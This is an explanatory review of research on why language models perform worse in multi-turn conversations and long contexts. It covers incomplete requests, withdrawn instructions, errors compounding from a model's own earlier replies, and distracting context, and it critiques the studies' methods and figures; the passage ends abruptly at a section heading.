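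This evidence is all correlational. A model that waits until the last message to answer has nearly the same information as one that got the complete request, so it would probably do better even if early answers were harmless. Showing that early answers cause the later failures would require removing them from the context and seeing whether the failures go away. Warning the model in the system prompt that the request would probably be incomplete and spread over several messages raised scores by only about 1%.

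### Did the models misunderstand the user?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues offered a different explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (February 2026). They argue that guessing early is reasonable for a model trained to be helpful, since users don't like endless questions. The model guesses what a typical user would want. If the real user then adds a detail without objecting to the guess, the model may treat this as approval even though the user didn't mean it that way. On this view, the model can still do the task but has misunderstood what the user wants.

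Liu and colleagues express this as a sum over everything the user might mean:

P(answer | conversation) = Σ P(answer | meaning) × P(meaning | conversation)

The formula multiplies two probabilities. The first is how likely the model is to give a particular answer once it has settled on a meaning, and the second is how likely it is to settle on that meaning after reading the conversation. The researchers think conversations lower only the second. A model that understands half of all requests and solves 90% of the ones it understands will solve about 45% overall. The formula also assumes that once the model has the right meaning, the rest of the conversation makes no difference. If so, telling the model exactly what the user wants should restore its full performance, even with the old messages still in the context.

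To close the gap, Liu and colleagues added a second model, called a mediator, that rewrites the conversation as one complete request for the first model to answer. Its instructions include a few rules that another model drew up by comparing failed conversations with the original requests. The researchers tested the mediator on the four tasks with right or wrong answers, after putting the pieces of each request into a more logical order. GPT-5.2 scored 92.7% with complete requests (though its four task scores average 91%), 48.5% with requests in pieces, and 72.6% with the mediator. GPT-4o-mini's scores, in the same order, were 86.9%, 53.6% and 73.9%.

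These gains are large, but the mediator both clarifies what the user wants and removes the old conversation, because the first model sees only the rewritten request. Its rules also require it to take facts only from the user and ignore the AI's replies. Removing the old replies could therefore also explain the gains.

Laban and colleagues had run a fairer test. At the end of a conversation, the simulated user repeated every piece of the request in one message, with the old messages still in the context. GPT-4o rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, well short of the 93.0% it scored with complete requests. GPT-4o-mini rose from 50.4% to 66.5%, a smaller gain than it got from the mediator, even though the mediator had to infer the user's requirements and this message stated them. The comparison is rough because the two studies differ in other ways, but it suggests that the mediator helped partly by removing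 the old conversation.

Training can reduce the gap between how models do in conversations and how they do with complete requests. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models by using a copy that saw the complete request to teach a copy that saw it in pieces. Afterwards, the models did 92–100% as well in conversations as with complete requests. These models were far smaller than the leading ones, but the results show that the gap is not a fixed limit. Liu and colleagues also claim that bigger models and better training cannot solve the problem by themselves, because the user has left out information that the model needs. That is true early in a conversation, but by the last message the user has supplied everything, and models do nearly as well when given all the pieces joined together as they do with the original request.

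### Have newer models improved?

Laban's team has since rerun the original test on newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6. The accuracy loss shrank only from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (February 2026). Python was the main exception, with some models losing just 10–20%.

A later study, *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), found much smaller losses from revealing details gradually. In its test conversations, the user could add a detail, correct one or switch to a related task. By the end of each conversation, the user wanted exactly what the original test question asked for, and only the final answer was scored. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-5.5 got right when each kind of change happened twice.

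| How the request developed | Maths | Database queries | Research questions | Software bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete in one message | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| User added details | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| User corrected details | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| User switched tasks | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Some of these differences are probably noise. The apparent benefit of corrections, for instance, comes from just two extra fixes among 50 software bugs. But switching tasks clearly hurt in maths and database queries, while adding details mattered much less there than in the original test.

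The improvement seems to come at least as much from how the simulated user talks as from newer models. Liu and colleagues and Tack and colleagues both used maths problems from the same collection, GSM8K. In the first study, GPT-5.2 fell from 94.5% to 69.6% when the problems came in pieces. In the second, the slightly older GPT-5.1 fell only from 98% to 97% when the user added details. That user added details only twice, in short scripted messages that copied every number exactly.

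Tack and colleagues also tested whether the number of messages itself lowered accuracy. GPT-5.1 solved 87% of the maths problems in four-message conversations containing one change of each kind. It solved 87.5% when three added messages only repeated earlier ones, and 82% when the added messages made more changes.

Misunderstanding seems to explain many of the failures after a switch. When asked after each message what the user now wanted, GPT-5.1 was right 98% of the time in conversations with two added details but only 82% in those with two switches. Giving GPT-5.5 a correct reminder of the current request with every message raised its database score after switches from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it scored when the whole request came in a single message.

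### Instructions that the user has withdrawn

People also change their minds. A user might ask for a program in Java and later decide on Python, or set a word limit and then drop it. The old instruction stays in the context, and the model has to work out that it no longer applies. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, September 2026) introduces IntentFlux, a test of how well models do this.

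The researchers started with tasks that software or another model could grade, then added two kinds of outdated material. The user first gave plausible but wrong values for some details and later replaced them. The user also made extra demands and later withdrew them, and the researchers kept these demands only if obeying them would change the grade. At the end, the user asked for the final answer without repeating what they still wanted.

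In the first experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash attempted 627 tasks at three levels of difficulty, with more outdated material at each level. Its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.476 at the easiest level to 0.419 and then to 0.384 at the hardest. The easiest conversations contained on average about one replaced value and 0.6 withdrawn demands, while the hardest contained 2.2 replaced values and 2.5 withdrawn demands. Scores fell most in programming but rose slightly for issuing commands to other software.

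The hardest conversations were also almost three times as long, averaging 37 turns instead of 13. To test whether length alone explained the decline, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B the complete request at the start of a conversation and then had the user keep confirming that nothing had changed. It scored 0.734, close to the 0.778 it scored when given the request in a single message. It scored 0.469 in conversations of the same length where the request did change. Maths was an exception, because the confirmations lowered the model's score as much as real changes did, from 0.952 to 0.667. The researchers attribute this to the model committing to an answer too early.

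Eight models from 2026 all had trouble with the changes. On a smaller set of 125 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 completely solved 59.2% when it got the final request in one message and 18.4% in the hardest conversations. GPT-5.4 fell from 60.8% to 22.4%. Some failures did not involve obeying an old instruction. The models often correctly left out a withdrawn item, and a common mistake with commands was putting a new value in the wrong place.

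Zhang and colleagues then tested the assumption behind the mismatch account. They kept the whole conversation in the context and, just before the final answer, gave Qwen3.5-122B an exact statement of what the user now wanted. Its average score rose from 0.367 to 0.549, still below the 0.778 it scored when the request came in one message with no history. The exact statement recovered about 44% of the loss. The rest remained even though the model no longer had to work out what the user meant, which suggests that the earlier conversation interferes with doing the task as well as with understanding it.

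That result comes from one model and 125 tasks, and another experiment in the same study suggests the opposite. In that experiment, Qwen3.5-122B acted as an agent on simulated jobs such as arranging deliveries and travel. Its score fell from 0.697 to 0.594 when the user changed their mind, but it scored 0.720 when the user restated the final request near the end. Restating the request may work better when the agent can still act on it than when it only has to produce a final answer. The agent completed 19% of jobs perfectly in all three cases, so the scores differed only in partial credit.

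### What simulated users cannot show

All these experiments used scripts or language models in place of people. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of their simulated user's messages and found that 96% expressed the intended change correctly, so sloppy messages are unlikely to explain the results. A more serious problem is that the simulated users follow a plan. In the original test, the user keeps supplying details even when the assistant has clearly made a wrong assumption. A real person who read "three hours" might well reply that Jay's snowballs are melting, so it must take longer.

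Laban and colleagues believe their results underestimate the problem, because real users can be vague, misunderstand replies or never supply a crucial fact. They may be right, but real users can also object to a bad answer immediately, and the simulations don't show which tendency matters more. They describe the test as a "stress test", not a measurement of natural conversations, so it can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary session goes wrong in this way. In one study they cite, people who had to convey a complete task through a chat gave all the information 34% of the time. Incomplete requests are therefore common, but the study doesn't show how many of them cause a model to make mistakes.

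Most of the tasks also have a definite answer and a complete request that someone had already written. People designing a web page or drafting a speech may not know what they want until they see a first attempt. An early answer is often useful to them even if it is wrong, and there is no complete first message to compare it with.

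## Do a model's earlier mistakes cause its later ones?

Laban and colleagues found only a correlation between early answers and later failures, and records of ordinary conversations also show only a correlation. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built from real patients' questions, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer 6.3% of the time after a right one and 38.6% after a wrong one. The first mistake may have misled the model. Or some patients may have had harder problems, and GPT-5 would have got both questions wrong even if it had never seen its first answer.

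Researchers can separate these possibilities by changing the model's earlier answers while keeping the user's questions the same. Several teams have done this, some more carefully than others.

### Why errors might lead to more errors

Predicting text well includes predicting its mistakes. On a page of sums, the next answer is more likely to be wrong if three earlier ones are wrong than if none are. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) suggests that the same is true of a model reading its own answers. If the conversation so far is full of errors, another error is a likely continuation, even when the model could have answered correctly in a fresh session.

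A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a text comes from one of two authors. The careful author gets 5% of answers wrong and the careless one gets 50% wrong, and nine texts in ten are by the careful author. The chance that the first answer is wrong is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095

If it does turn out to be wrong, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the author is the careless one:

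P(careless | wrong) = (0.1 × 0.5) / 0.095 ≈ 0.53

The chance that the second answer is also wrong is now 0.47 × 0.05 + 0.53 × 0.5, or about 29%. The chance that the next answer is wrong rises to 46% after two wrong answers in a row and to almost 50% after three. The risk falls more slowly, and after a single wrong answer it takes four right ones to bring it back below 9.5%.

This is only an illustration, and a real model need not contain anything like the two authors. But it shows how a system that predicts text well could do worse after a mistake without losing any knowledge. The same calculation also supports the explanation that the medical figures don't come from earlier mistakes causing later ones. If we replace "careless author" with "difficult patient history", one wrong answer becomes evidence that the next question will be hard too. The error rate would then triple after a mistake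 even if the model didn't use its earlier answers.

A rising error rate is also different from errors that merely add up. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has only an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, because 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5. Its last step is still as reliable as its first. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a rough formula for the case where errors do affect later steps. If q is the error rate with a clean history and c is the strength of the effect, the error rate at step t is about

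q × (1 + c)^(t − 1)

With q at 1% and c at 0.03, the rate would reach about 19% by the hundredth step. Nobody has fitted the formula to data, and it stops being valid once the predicted rate gets too high, but it shows that a small effect could matter a lot in a long session.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested their idea on a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn the user names a word, and the model adds its number to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, even though a turn was not marked wrong just for starting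 from a wrong total.

Longer conversations contain both more text and more mistakes. To separate the two effects, the researchers wrote the model's side of the conversation themselves, chose what share of the earlier totals would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a perfect history, the models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added more errors, even though the conversation stayed the same length. Each turn brought a new word to look up and add, so repeating an old answer can't explain the result.

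Three models with more than 200 billion weights, including DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this weakness comes from models' ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Larger models are better at this, so they may also follow bad examples more readily.

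Reasoning made a much bigger difference. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right answer, may weaken its tendency to produce the most likely continuation. The software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasoned from scratch each time, without referring back to its old answers.

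Asking ordinary models to write out their steps did not have the same effect. Their accuracy still fell when the history contained more errors. Deleting the written steps from those models' earlier turns, leaving only the answers, made them stop writing steps altogether, apparently because they copied the answer-only format.

Telling Gemma 3 to check its previous total before continuing helped at first, but the checking used up the context window and performance then collapsed. The same instruction hardly helped the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Showing Gemma 3 only the most recent turns worked better, though leaving out earlier turns is easy in this task because the model needs only the latest total.

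It is less clear how often this happens in real work. Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs by AI agents, looking for agents that repeated or built on earlier mistakes. They judged that about 20% of failures in GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled their effect, as did 33% in an online shopping test and 48% in a test set in a simulated household. Nobody reran the tasks with the earlier mistakes removed, so some of the agents may have failed because they were unable to do the task.

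### When the old answer is there to copy

When a programmer keeps asking for a fix to a stubborn bug, the model can repeat its earlier answer or make a new mistake. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation in ten models. In the main set-up, the user asks a question, the assistant gives a wrong answer, and the user repeats the question without comment. In most tests, the researchers inserted the wrong answer up to five times. In another version, the user asks only once but suggests the wrong answer.

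The table shows the percentage of right answers to 43 questions about shapes, such as how they intersect.

| Model | No wrong answer in the context | Assistant had given it twice | User suggested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6 | 79.3 | 68.6 |

Nam and colleagues report that scores fell on average by 38% of their original value on these questions and by 40% in programming. The drop varied widely between models. When the mistake appeared to be the assistant's own, GPT-4.1 lost almost two thirds of its score, while Sonnet 4.6 lost 6%. A user could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether earlier mistakes matter, depending on which of the two they used.

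The programming figure also depends on how the researchers chose the problems. They ran each model on 511 problems and kept 50 that it had failed on its first try. Each model was therefore tested on a different set of problems, which it was already likely to get wrong, so the 40% drop doesn't describe programming in general. But it may be a fair guide to the programmer's situation, because people usually retry only after a failure. The shape questions weren't selected this way, and the average drop there was about the same.

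Nam and colleagues say that a model's initial ability at a problem is a poor guide to whether it will resist a wrong answer. That is true of GPT-4.1 and most of the smaller models they tested, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 were considerably more likely to resist the wrong answer on questions they scored well on without it. The correlation between scores on each question with and without the wrong answer was at least 0.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 0.5 and 0.75 for Sonnet 4.6.

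More repetitions lowered scores further. Across six multiple-choice tests, Qwen3-4B's average score fell from 65% with no mistakes in the context to 59% with one and 49% with five. Gemma 2 2B's fell from 41% to 24% and then 16%. The first mistake lowered scores more than any later one, as in the example of the two authors. But each extra mistake also made the conversation longer, so this test doesn't separate the effect of errors from the effect of length as well as the running-total test does.

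The models' wrong answers show that they were copying the earlier answer rather than imitating a careless author, whose errors would vary. On graduate-level science questions with four options, the researchers picked one of the three wrong options at random and gave it as the assistant's earlier answer. A model that ignored it would choose that option in about a third of its mistakes. After ten repetitions, that option accounted for between 75% and 99% of the mistakes, depending on the model.

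Models can also copy their earlier answers when those answers are correct. Nam and colleagues wrote correct but unusual solutions to five programming problems. In one problem, the program must decide whether a single swap can put a given ordering of the letters a, b and c into alphabetical order. The unusual solution lists all six possible orders and the answer for each. After seeing that solution as its own earlier reply, Sonnet 4.6 reproduced it exactly in all 50 attempts. Without it, the model had written 13 different programs. Five problems are too few to show how common this is, but the results suggest that a clumsy solution that happens to work can set the approach for the rest of a session.

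Asking an identical question five times in one conversation is unusual. Real users complain, paste in error messages or change the request, which gives the model information that Nam and colleagues deliberately withheld. Their results show how strongly a wrong answer can influence the next one when nobody objects to it.

### How much do models need their own replies?

Huang and colleagues took 350 real conversations, each with five to ten exchanges, and had four models answer the users' messages again with less of the conversation history. GPT-5 then compared each new answer with one written from the full history, judging which was better and which stuck closer to the topic. One of the researchers checked 80 of these verdicts and agreed with more than 90% of them.

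The table shows how many of the four models did about as well with the shortened history as with the full one. The researchers counted small drops in performance as no difference.

| What the model could see | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the last exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the user's messages | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
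| None of the history | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The summaries did best and often beat the full history. They also made the new answers about 25% shorter. In one conversation, the assistant had written a long function that split up documents, and the user later asked for a different function to test how a text divides into sentences. With the full history, the model mostly rewrote the old function and never produced the one the user had named. When a one-sentence summary replaced the old reply, the model wrote the right function, and its answer was a quarter as long.

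Models could manage with so little partly because 36.4% of the users' later messages were new requests that made sense on their own. Another 30.5% gave specific feedback, such as asking for Python instead of Java, which a model can often follow by starting again from the user's earlier messages. The remaining 33.1% referred back without saying what to change, like "Reflect on your response".

These results show that models often don't need their old replies, but not that the replies do harm. Assistant omission, in which the model sees only the user's messages, lowered quality overall, mostly because some follow-ups make no sense without the reply they refer to. The old replies in the main experiment also came from whichever assistant the user had originally talked to, not from the model under test. When Huang and colleagues gave each model its own replies instead, omitting them improved the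 results of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, but GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B still gave better answers with the replies included.

The team also trained a small program to predict when to keep the old replies. It preserved over 99% of the full history's performance while using 87% of the text. But it did not predict very accurately which answer the judge would prefer, and no single feature of a conversation was a reliable guide. It is hard to know in advance whether an old reply will help or hurt, even with the whole conversation to look at.

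Maths problems give a clearer test of harm because the answers are right or wrong. Huang and colleagues reused 103 of the problems that Laban and colleagues had split into pieces. They removed the assistant's earlier replies from the context, which the original study had not done, and this recovered part of the lost accuracy. The user's messages were the same, so the model's earlier replies caused at least some of the failures.

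In one of these problems, John has an 80-foot tree, makes 80% of it into four-foot logs, gets five planks from each log and sells them for $1.20 apiece. The correct answer is $96. Qwen3-4B was given the height first and assumed the tree was a cylinder ten inches across, with a volume of 44.2 cubic feet. It used that figure in every later step and got 81.5 planks and $97.80. The assumed width would have cancelled out if the arithmetic had been exact, but the model miscalculated the volume, which should have been about 43.6 cubic feet. The needless assumption thus added a calculation in which the model made a small error, and it never went back to check either. With only John's details in the context, it counted 16 logs and got the right answer.

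### How common is context pollution?

Huang and colleagues estimated how often a model's earlier replies harm its later ones in ordinary use. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 check GPT-5.2's answers in 150 real conversations for harmful material carried over from an earlier reply. Haiku found it in 104 of 729 answers (14%), and 39% of the conversations had at least one such answer.

The researchers sorted the cases into five types:

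- Intent override, with 39 cases, means that the model sticks to the plan or style of an earlier reply and ignores what the user now wants. Qwen3-4B, for example, answered "Reflect on your response" with another tutorial like the one it had just written.
- Code carryover, with 30 cases, includes the distance setting that GPT-5.2 copied from its UMAP code into its t-SNE code.
- Factual hallucination carryover, with 27 cases, means repeating an invented fact. Qwen3-4B listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale* as novels with child narrators, then put both into the abstract of a research paper.
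- Reasoning trace carryover, with six cases, means repeating a bad habit of thought. In one example, Qwen3-4B's reasoning about a recipe program contained about 30 suggestions beginning with "Also", and its reasoning two messages later contained more than 50.
- Formula carryover, with one case, means reusing a formula wrongly. DeepSeek's model brought back an equation for temperature from an earlier reply and got its effect backwards.

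The counts add up to 103, one short of the total. The 14% is a rough estimate. Haiku's average confidence in the three main types was only about 75%, and the researchers confirmed some of its findings by hand but don't give a rate of false alarms. A model can also repeat a mistake without copying it. One that has learned something false about *The Bell Jar* could make the same error twice even without access to its first answer.

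Huang and colleagues then tested whether the cause was the content of the old replies or just the amount of text. In the 96 cases of the three main types, they replaced every earlier reply with unrelated text of the same length, from Wikipedia or, for the code cases, from a collection of Python programs. GPT-5.2 answered again, and Haiku found no pollution in any of the new answers. The researchers conclude that the content matters more than the length.

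The conclusion may be right, but this test was almost certain to support it. Haiku checked the new answers for material carried over from earlier replies, and the replacement text no longer contained the UMAP code or the invented fact. The new answers could have been worse in other ways and still passed.

A second problem is that Huang and colleagues regenerated only answers that Haiku had already flagged, and they describe doing so only with the replacement text. Some of those answers would probably have improved by chance on a second attempt with the original history. At one extreme, if GPT-5.2 had the same 14% chance of a polluted answer at every turn, asking again with nothing changed would clear about 82 of the 96 cases. At the other extreme, all 96 answers would be polluted again. Regenerating the same turns several times with the original replies would show how many improve by chance,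 but the researchers report no such comparison.

### Comparing the same questions with and without the replies

Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026) avoid both problems in *The Cost of Conversation*. They showed models frames from a short video and asked, for example, which object the user was thinking of. The user gave clues, such as that the object collides with something blue, either in a single list or one message at a time. The video stayed in the context throughout. Across 18 models, average accuracy was 50.0% with the single list and 39.3% with separate messages.

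For six of the models, the researchers changed the assistant's earlier replies in 3,218 of these conversations and asked for the final answer again. They included every conversation in the set, whether or not the model had originally got it right, and scored the answers against the known solution, so lucky second attempts can't produce an apparent improvement. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

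| Model | Original replies | Replies removed | Every reply changed to "Noted." | Same wrong answer in every reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.6 | 50.8 | 47.1 | 15.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.1 | 45.1 | 42.5 | 17.6 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 40.4 | 52.5 | 49.2 | 23.2 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 22.4 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 5.9 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 20.8 | 27.1 | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.2 | 53.8 | 55.1 | 46.0 |

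Removing the models' own replies raised accuracy for all six models, by 2 to 12 points. This is good evidence that a model's own replies can cause later errors, although most of the models still scored lower than when they got all the clues at once. For the five smaller models, consistently wrong replies lowered accuracy far more than the original replies did. GPT-4.1 lost only two more points, perhaps because bad suggestions affect it less, or because many of its original replies were already wrong guesses.

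A model can also copy harmless replies. When every earlier reply was "Noted.", Kimi-VL-A3B gave "Noted." as its final answer in 2,126 of the 3,218 conversations.

In another experiment, the researchers greyed out either the frames that showed the relevant events or an equal number of other frames. A model that uses the video should do worse without the relevant frames than without the others. When the whole question came in one message, hiding the relevant frames lowered seven models' scores by an average of 15 points more than hiding the others. The difference was only 5.7 points in the message-by-message conversations, but it rose to 13.7 when the researchers removed the assistant's replies. This suggests that a model with its earlier replies in the context relies on them instead of the video, even though the video is still available.

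OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was an exception to much of this. It lost the least when the clues came one by one, and it still used the video well with its replies in view. This fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that reasoning protects against earlier errors, but the protection is incomplete. Gemini 2.5 Pro could reason before answering in the *Pigeonholing* tests and still lost about 40% of its score on the shape questions, and GPT-5.2 was reasoning at a medium setting when it copied its UMAP code. Reasoning may help most when the model can easily work out the answer again from the original material, as it can with a sum or a video.

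### Is a polluted conversation just an unfamiliar one?

Context pollution and task familiarity may be overlapping explanations. The context can spoil a model's answer even when the task is an everyday one, such as fixing a Python program. A model may handle a conversation containing five failed attempts badly because its training included few like it.

Researchers have long known of a related problem called exposure bias. A model learns mostly from text written by people, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes, so it can end up in situations that didn't occur in training. Sinha and colleagues compare their results to this problem and note that reinforcement learning was an early proposed fix, because it trains the model on its own output.

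Nam and colleagues trained three small models by reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions, rewarding correct answers. They trained one version of each model on clean prompts and another on prompts with wrong answers added, either as the assistant's earlier replies or as the user's suggestion. They then tested both versions on prompts containing wrong answers. Compared with training on clean prompts, training with the added errors raised accuracy by 43% when the mistakes were the assistant's and by 60% when they were the user's. Some of the gains carried over to tests that the models had not trained on.

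If training on bad contexts makes a model better at handling them, part of the harm from pollution must come from a lack of such training. The two main explanations therefore overlap, because the model is dealing with a familiar task in an unfamiliar state of the conversation. A new model could handle a messy session much better than its predecessor without being any better at the task.

However, the averages overstate how completely training with errors fixed the problem. The 60% is partly due to how badly ordinary training went. On a set of school science questions with a wrong suggestion from the user, Qwen2.5-3B scored 72% before any extra training and only 14% after ordinary training. Training with errors brought it to 92%, about what it had scored with no wrong suggestion. But on the graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-4B scored 41% with a clean context and 17% after three wrong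 replies, and training with errors raised the 17% to just 18%.

The models also gained much less when they had to recover from their own mistakes. Nam and colleagues point out that ignoring an inserted mistake and recovering from a real one are different skills. A model can learn to ignore a wrong answer that someone else inserted and still not know the right one. In a real session, the model usually made the mistake because the problem was hard for it, and removing the mistake doesn't make the problem easier.

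Finding the mistake is another obstacle. Earlier research cited in *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) found that models struggle to correct themselves without outside help but can often fix an error once someone tells them where it is. Huang and colleagues give an example from a real conversation with GPT-4. A user's program was supposed to keep a population of ten individuals but sometimes ended up with five or seven. GPT-4's first fix left two, its second left eight and its third left two again. The user reported the wrong number each time but didn't know which part of the program was at fault. GPT-4 kept rearranging the same two variables without checking the function that created new individuals. After the third failure, the user asked for a summary to paste into a new chat.

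## Does a long context do harm when nothing in it is wrong?

Moving to a new chat, as that user did, discards much more than the failed fixes. Most of the text in a long session is correct or irrelevant, such as old questions, working code and files the model opened but didn't need. If length alone lowers quality, a session could get worse even with no mistakes in it. Sinha and colleagues found an early sign of this in their running-total task, where accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when every earlier total was right.

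### How attention spreads over a context

A language model draws on its context through a mechanism called attention. To compute each new token, it gives every earlier token a score for relevance and turns the scores into weights:

weight of token i = exp(score of i) / Σ exp(score of j)

The attention weights on all the tokens in the context add up to 1, so each extra token slightly reduces the weight on the others.

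Suppose one token holds the fact the model needs and scores 5 points higher than each of the others. It gets 60% of the attention weight among 100 other tokens but only 1.5% among 10,000. If the model has learned to score it 12 points higher, it keeps 94% even among 10,000. So irrelevant text may do little harm if the model scores it far below the text that matters. Text that resembles the answer is a harder problem because it also gets a high score. A single lookalike with the same score gets as much weight as the right token, even in a short context. Real models repeat this calculation many times in parallel and over many layers, so these figures only illustrate the two problems.

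*Lost in the Middle* (Nelson Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that models of the time made least use of facts near the middle of a long context. *General Decision Models* (2026) found the same pattern in two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, with contexts of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

### Finding one sentence in a long document

Chroma's July 2025 study used a common test called "needle in a haystack", in which researchers hide a sentence in a long text and ask the model about it. Most models score nearly perfectly when the question and the sentence share the same words, but Chroma made the match less obvious. One question asked for the best writing advice the user had got from a college classmate, and the researchers wrote eight possible answers, some worded much less like the question than others. They then kept each question and answer the same while adding more essays or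 scientific papers around the answer.

All 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse as the text grew. They declined faster when the answer's wording was less like the question's. The better models could find even the poorly matched answers in short texts, so the matches were not too difficult in themselves.

The researchers also added sentences that resembled the answer, such as advice from a college professor when the answer was advice from a classmate. One of these sentences lowered scores, four lowered them further, and the drop was larger in longer texts. Claude models tended to say that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a wrong one confidently. A user might call Claude useless and GPT unreliable, although both had trouble telling the answer from similar sentences.

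All 18 models were better at finding the hidden sentence when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding essays or papers at random than when it left them in order. Chroma has no explanation for this result, which is surprising because one might expect the hidden sentence to stand out more in a coherent essay.

A more realistic test used 306 questions about a user's past chats. The models answered them once from a full history of about 113,000 tokens and once from the relevant parts alone, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Letting the models reason first improved both scores but didn't close the gap.

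Chroma has a commercial interest in showing that long contexts do harm, because it sells software that picks out relevant passages so that a model needn't read everything. But it published its code, and researchers without that interest have since found similar declines. A bigger problem is that a longer text also makes the search harder, because the model has more sentences to rule out when answering the same question. Chroma's results therefore don't show whether length would still do harm once a model had found the information it needed.

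### When the model has already found the facts

Du, Tian and colleagues tried to remove the need to search for the relevant facts in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025). They put the facts at the beginning of the prompt, the question at the end and filler in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly. Its accuracy at solving them was still 24% lower than without the filler.

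Essays might distract a model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. In one example problem, x1 = 100, x2 = x1, and x3 = x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model correctly calculated that x2 = 100. Three lines later, it wrote that it didn't have the value of x2 and couldn't solve the problem.

One test hid the filler from the attention mechanism, so the model could attend only to the facts and the question, which were up to 30,000 positions apart. Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list of 50 fell from 97% to 47%, and its accuracy at programming fell from 57% to 7%. Hidden tokens get no attention weight, so diluted attention can't explain these drops. Du and colleagues connect them to training, which gives models uneven practice with different positions in a text. If they are right, part of the length effect comes from the model's unfamiliarity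 with such long distances between the parts of a task.

Larger commercial models performed much better with the blank spaces. GPT-4o still added the numbers perfectly after 30,000 blank spaces, though it lost 7 points on elementary maths. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the same maths problems. Claude appeared to lose 68 points on general knowledge, but its published results are hard to trust because its scores for adding numbers match its scores for programming at every length.

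### Text that resembles the answer

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of unneeded text on 11 tests. It gave seven reasoning models each problem alone, with a random document, with an unrelated chat, or with a passage that another model had written to resemble the problem without helping to solve it. The table shows some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores.

| Task | Nothing added | Random document | Unrelated chat | Lookalike passage |
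|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that combine several documents | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| Competition maths | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Graduate-level science | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Customer service for a shop | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |

Lookalike passages did the most damage when the model had to take its answer from supplied text. In maths, where it had to work the answer out, they did about as much harm as an unrelated chat and slightly less than a random document. An unrelated chat nearly halved the customer service scores, which is the most worrying result for people who use agents.

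The study's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, overstates the typical loss. It comes from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and depends on averaging scores with the harmonic mean, which is very sensitive to low scores. One of this model's 11 scores fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which sharply lowered the average. An ordinary average of the same scores falls by 45%. Lee and colleagues also attribute the drop in Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a social bias test, from 94.0 to 60.5, to random text. In their own results, the lookalike passages caused that drop, while a random document lowered the score only to 90.0.

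To find where the errors came from, the researchers measured attention in Qwen3-4B as it solved simple arithmetic problems with irrelevant numbers added. In one problem, the user has a cat and a dog, and the prompt adds a probability that they have certain weights. Attention to the added numbers was much higher when the model answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly. This would be expected if similar numbers compete for attention, but a model that is already going wrong might also attend more to irrelevant numbers.

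### A steady average that hides changes

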